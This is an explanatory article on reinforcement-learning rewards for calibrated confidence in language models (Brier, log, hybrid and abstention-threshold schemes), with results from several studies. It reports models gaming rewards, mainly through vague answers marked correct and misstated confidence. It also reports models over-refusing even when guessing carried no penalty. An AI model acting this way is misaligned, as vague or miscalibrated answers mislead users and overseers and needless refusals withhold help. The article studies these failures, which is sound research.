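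The Brier-only result looks much better than Tan and colleagues' near-zero accuracy, probably because the two experiments used different versions of the score. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* attributes the "Unknown" answers to the low reward for correct guesses made with little confidence. Under the plain Brier score, such a guess would get almost the worst possible reward, −1, and a wrong guess with the same confidence would get almost the best. The explanation instead fits the version of the Brier score that counts all possible answers, in which the reward for being right at confidence p is 2p higher than the reward for being wrong. That version is already the same as RLCR's reward.

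If so, the combined reward counts correctness twice, and its highest expected value is q + q², where q is the probability that the answer is correct. An answer with a 10% chance of being correct then has an expected reward of up to 0.11 instead of 0.01, which would explain why the model started to guess. The second bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model can't increase it by exaggerating its confidence.

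On yes-or-no questions the model trained on the Brier score alone. No bonus is necessary there, because the question fixes the event.

### From abstention to the Brier reward

The same combined reward can be derived from a test that lets the model decline to answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, start from a scheme by Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The threshold t is between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has chance q expects

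q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when q, the model's probability of being right, is above t, so the model should answer only if its confidence is above t. At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and it takes three right answers to make up for it.

Wu and colleagues first chose the threshold at random for each question and stated it in the prompt. But the model refused about equally often whatever the threshold, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong guesses carry no penalty.

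They then asked for a confidence p instead, and let the grader apply the threshold. If p is below t, the grader counts the response as an abstention. They also rescaled the rewards to 1 for a correct answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight gives

- 2p − p² if the answer is right
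- −p² if it is wrong

These are RLCR's rewards. The derivation resembles the one with ticket prices in the section on honest probabilities, with the threshold as the price, and it shows why a model can't gain by giving a wrong answer. Giving a confidence of zero is the same as abstaining at every threshold, which earns an average reward of 0. An honest model answers only at the thresholds where it expects to gain by answering, so giving an answer that is more likely to be correct can only raise its expected reward.

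Different weights give different rewards, as with the ticket prices. For example, the weight that produces the log score, with its extremes cut off, gives a clipped log score that includes a reward for correctness. Tan and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, every reward that gives no incentive for wrong answers is a weighted average of this kind plus a fixed amount that depends on whether the answer is right. That amount must be at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones.

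Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with the equal-weight version. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the model got 39.5% right, compared with 36.1% after training on correctness alone. Its smoothed ECE was 0.177, compared with 0.560. Its Brier loss was 0.161, below the 0.239 it would have had by always stating 39.5% confidence, so its confidence was higher, on average, for the problems it got right.

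The improvement from calibration training on mathematics carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, training lowered the smoothed ECE from 0.821 to 0.459, but the model was still extremely overconfident. It answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly and had a Brier loss of 0.341. Stating 5.8% confidence every time would have given a loss of 0.055.

### Separate credit for the answer and the confidence

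A designer can apply the correctness reward and the scoring rule to different parts of the response instead of adding them together. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) uses the correctness reward to update only the solution, and the scoring rule to update only the analysis and the stated confidence. A wrong answer may make calibration easier, but the solution isn't rewarded for that.

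To judge whether a stated confidence was good, the method compares it with those of other right rollouts if the answer was right, or other wrong rollouts if it was wrong. Otherwise, the confidence part of a response would get credit or blame for how hard it was to score well after that particular solution. Each group needs enough right and wrong rollouts to make the comparison.

With the log score in a single combined reward, the model often learned to refuse to answer and state an extremely low confidence. With separate credit, Qwen2.5-7B learned normally from the log score, though slowly. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 69.7% after 512 training steps and 76.7% after 1,024, with an ECE of 0.03 both times. With the Brier score, it reached 75.1% after 512 steps. This suggests that the log score causes trouble because it is allowed to influence the choice of answer.

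### Rewards that lean towards high or low confidence

Among rewards that don't favour wrong answers, a designer can still choose whether to penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more. Tan and colleagues arrange such rewards on a range. Correctness alone, which ignores the stated confidence, is at one end. Correctness plus Brier is in the middle and penalises equal errors in either direction equally. A hybrid reward is at the other end and gives p for a right answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. It behaves like the log score near 100% but avoids the log score's problem near zero.

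The table shows how much expected reward a model loses by misstating its confidence in an answer that has a 70% chance of being correct. "Overconfidence-1000" is one of Tan and colleagues' rewards that come close to rewarding correctness alone.

| Reward | Loss from stating 50% | Loss from stating 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
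| Hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

In the experiments, models were generally more overconfident when their training reward was closer to rewarding only correctness. This held for three language models, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses were badly formatted. On BigMath, the models trained with the correctness-plus-Brier reward and the hybrid reward were both well calibrated.

On DeepMath, training with the hybrid reward instead of correctness alone lowered accuracy from 53% to 33% on easy problems and from 42% to 29% on hard ones. The hybrid doesn't favour wrong answers, but it gives even less for uncertain ones than RLCR (correctness plus Brier) does. For an answer with a 40% chance of being correct, the highest expected reward is 0.09 under the hybrid, 0.16 under RLCR and 0.40 under correctness alone. That may have given the model too little incentive to work on difficult problems.

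Lee and Lee's own method changes the best report itself. Their model also states a confidence r that its reasoning is sound. To RLCR's reward they add a penalty proportional to (p − r)² for right answers and to r² for wrong ones. If both penalties have weight w, the best stated confidence in the answer is

p = q / (1 + w · q(1 − q))

The best confidence to state is below q for every uncertain answer. With w = 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 58%. Giving the most likely answer is still best, but the reward for confidence is no longer proper and favours underconfidence.

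On unfamiliar tasks, the method lowered ECE from RLCR's 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B. Both RLCR models were probably overconfident on these tasks, so a reward that lowers confidence could improve calibration without teaching the model to judge its answers better. AUC did rise for Qwen3-8B, from 0.66 to 0.69, but not for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Vague answers that count as correct

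Rewarding correctness discourages wrong answers, but it can encourage vague ones. Suppose someone asks who will be the next head of the central bank, and the model's best guess is a particular deputy governor, who has a 40% chance. Suppose the grader would also accept "a current or former official of the bank", which has a 90% chance of being correct. If the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, the expected reward under RLCR is 0.16 for naming the deputy governor and 0.81 for the vaguer answer, even though the vaguer answer is nearly useless.

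No scoring rule for confidence can stop a model from gaining by giving vague answers if those answers are marked correct. Damani and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer on HotpotQA, which gives vague answers no credit but also rejects correct answers that are worded differently. On several other tests they used a language model as the judge, which can accept different wording but must also judge whether an answer is specific enough.

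Longer responses make the problem harder because they contain many claims. Wu and colleagues trained a model to state a confidence for each step of a solution, although they knew only whether the final answer was right. In one version, they multiplied the confidences and scored the product. Ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the whole solution, so the model can be well calibrated on whole solutions while being overconfident about every step in a wrong one. Scoring the lowest confidence instead gave better calibration for individual steps, with a smoothed ECE of 0.258 rather than 0.311.

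### Scoring what a reader learns

An earlier approach scores the forecasts a reader can make from the text. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write a paragraph on a topic. A reader used the paragraph to give probabilities for the possible answers to a related question, and the reward was the log of the probability given to the true answer.

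This makes it possible to grade verbal hedges, which an ordinary scoring rule can't do. If a medical note says only "a possible infection", a reader has to spread probability over many diagnoses, and the true one gets little. If the note calls pneumonia likely and bronchitis possible, the reader can put most of the probability on those two. The model also can't gain by naming a wrong answer with no confidence, because the reward depends on the probability assigned to the true answer.

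Training had two stages:

1. Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs on the same topic from the untrained model. Another language model summarised them, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and Llama learned to imitate the summaries.
2. They trained Llama by reinforcement learning, using a pair of language models as the reader. One extracted candidate answers from the paragraph, and the other gave each a probability.

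The reader's probabilities were not guaranteed to add up to 100%. Without a correction, a paragraph that gave two different answers as certain could get the maximum reward if either was true. Band and colleagues subtracted a penalty for totals other than 100% and proved that a large enough penalty makes the reward strictly proper again.

Readers of the calibrated model's paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of paragraphs from a model trained by reinforcement learning for factual accuracy alone, with equal or better accuracy. This was true of both human and simulated readers, even though no humans took part in training. The forecasts covered a wide range of probabilities, so the model had not learned to express the same average confidence about everything.

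Band and colleagues also asked the models for short biographies and checked each claim separately. After the first stage, Llama's claims were already more accurate than those of the model trained for factual accuracy. Band and colleagues attribute this surprising result to a larger share of claims that were less precise but still correct. In the question-answering tests, the model didn't choose the question, so a paragraph that left out the relevant detail would have led to a poor forecast. In the biographies, the model chose which claims to make, and the accuracy measure gave a vague true claim as much credit as a precise one.
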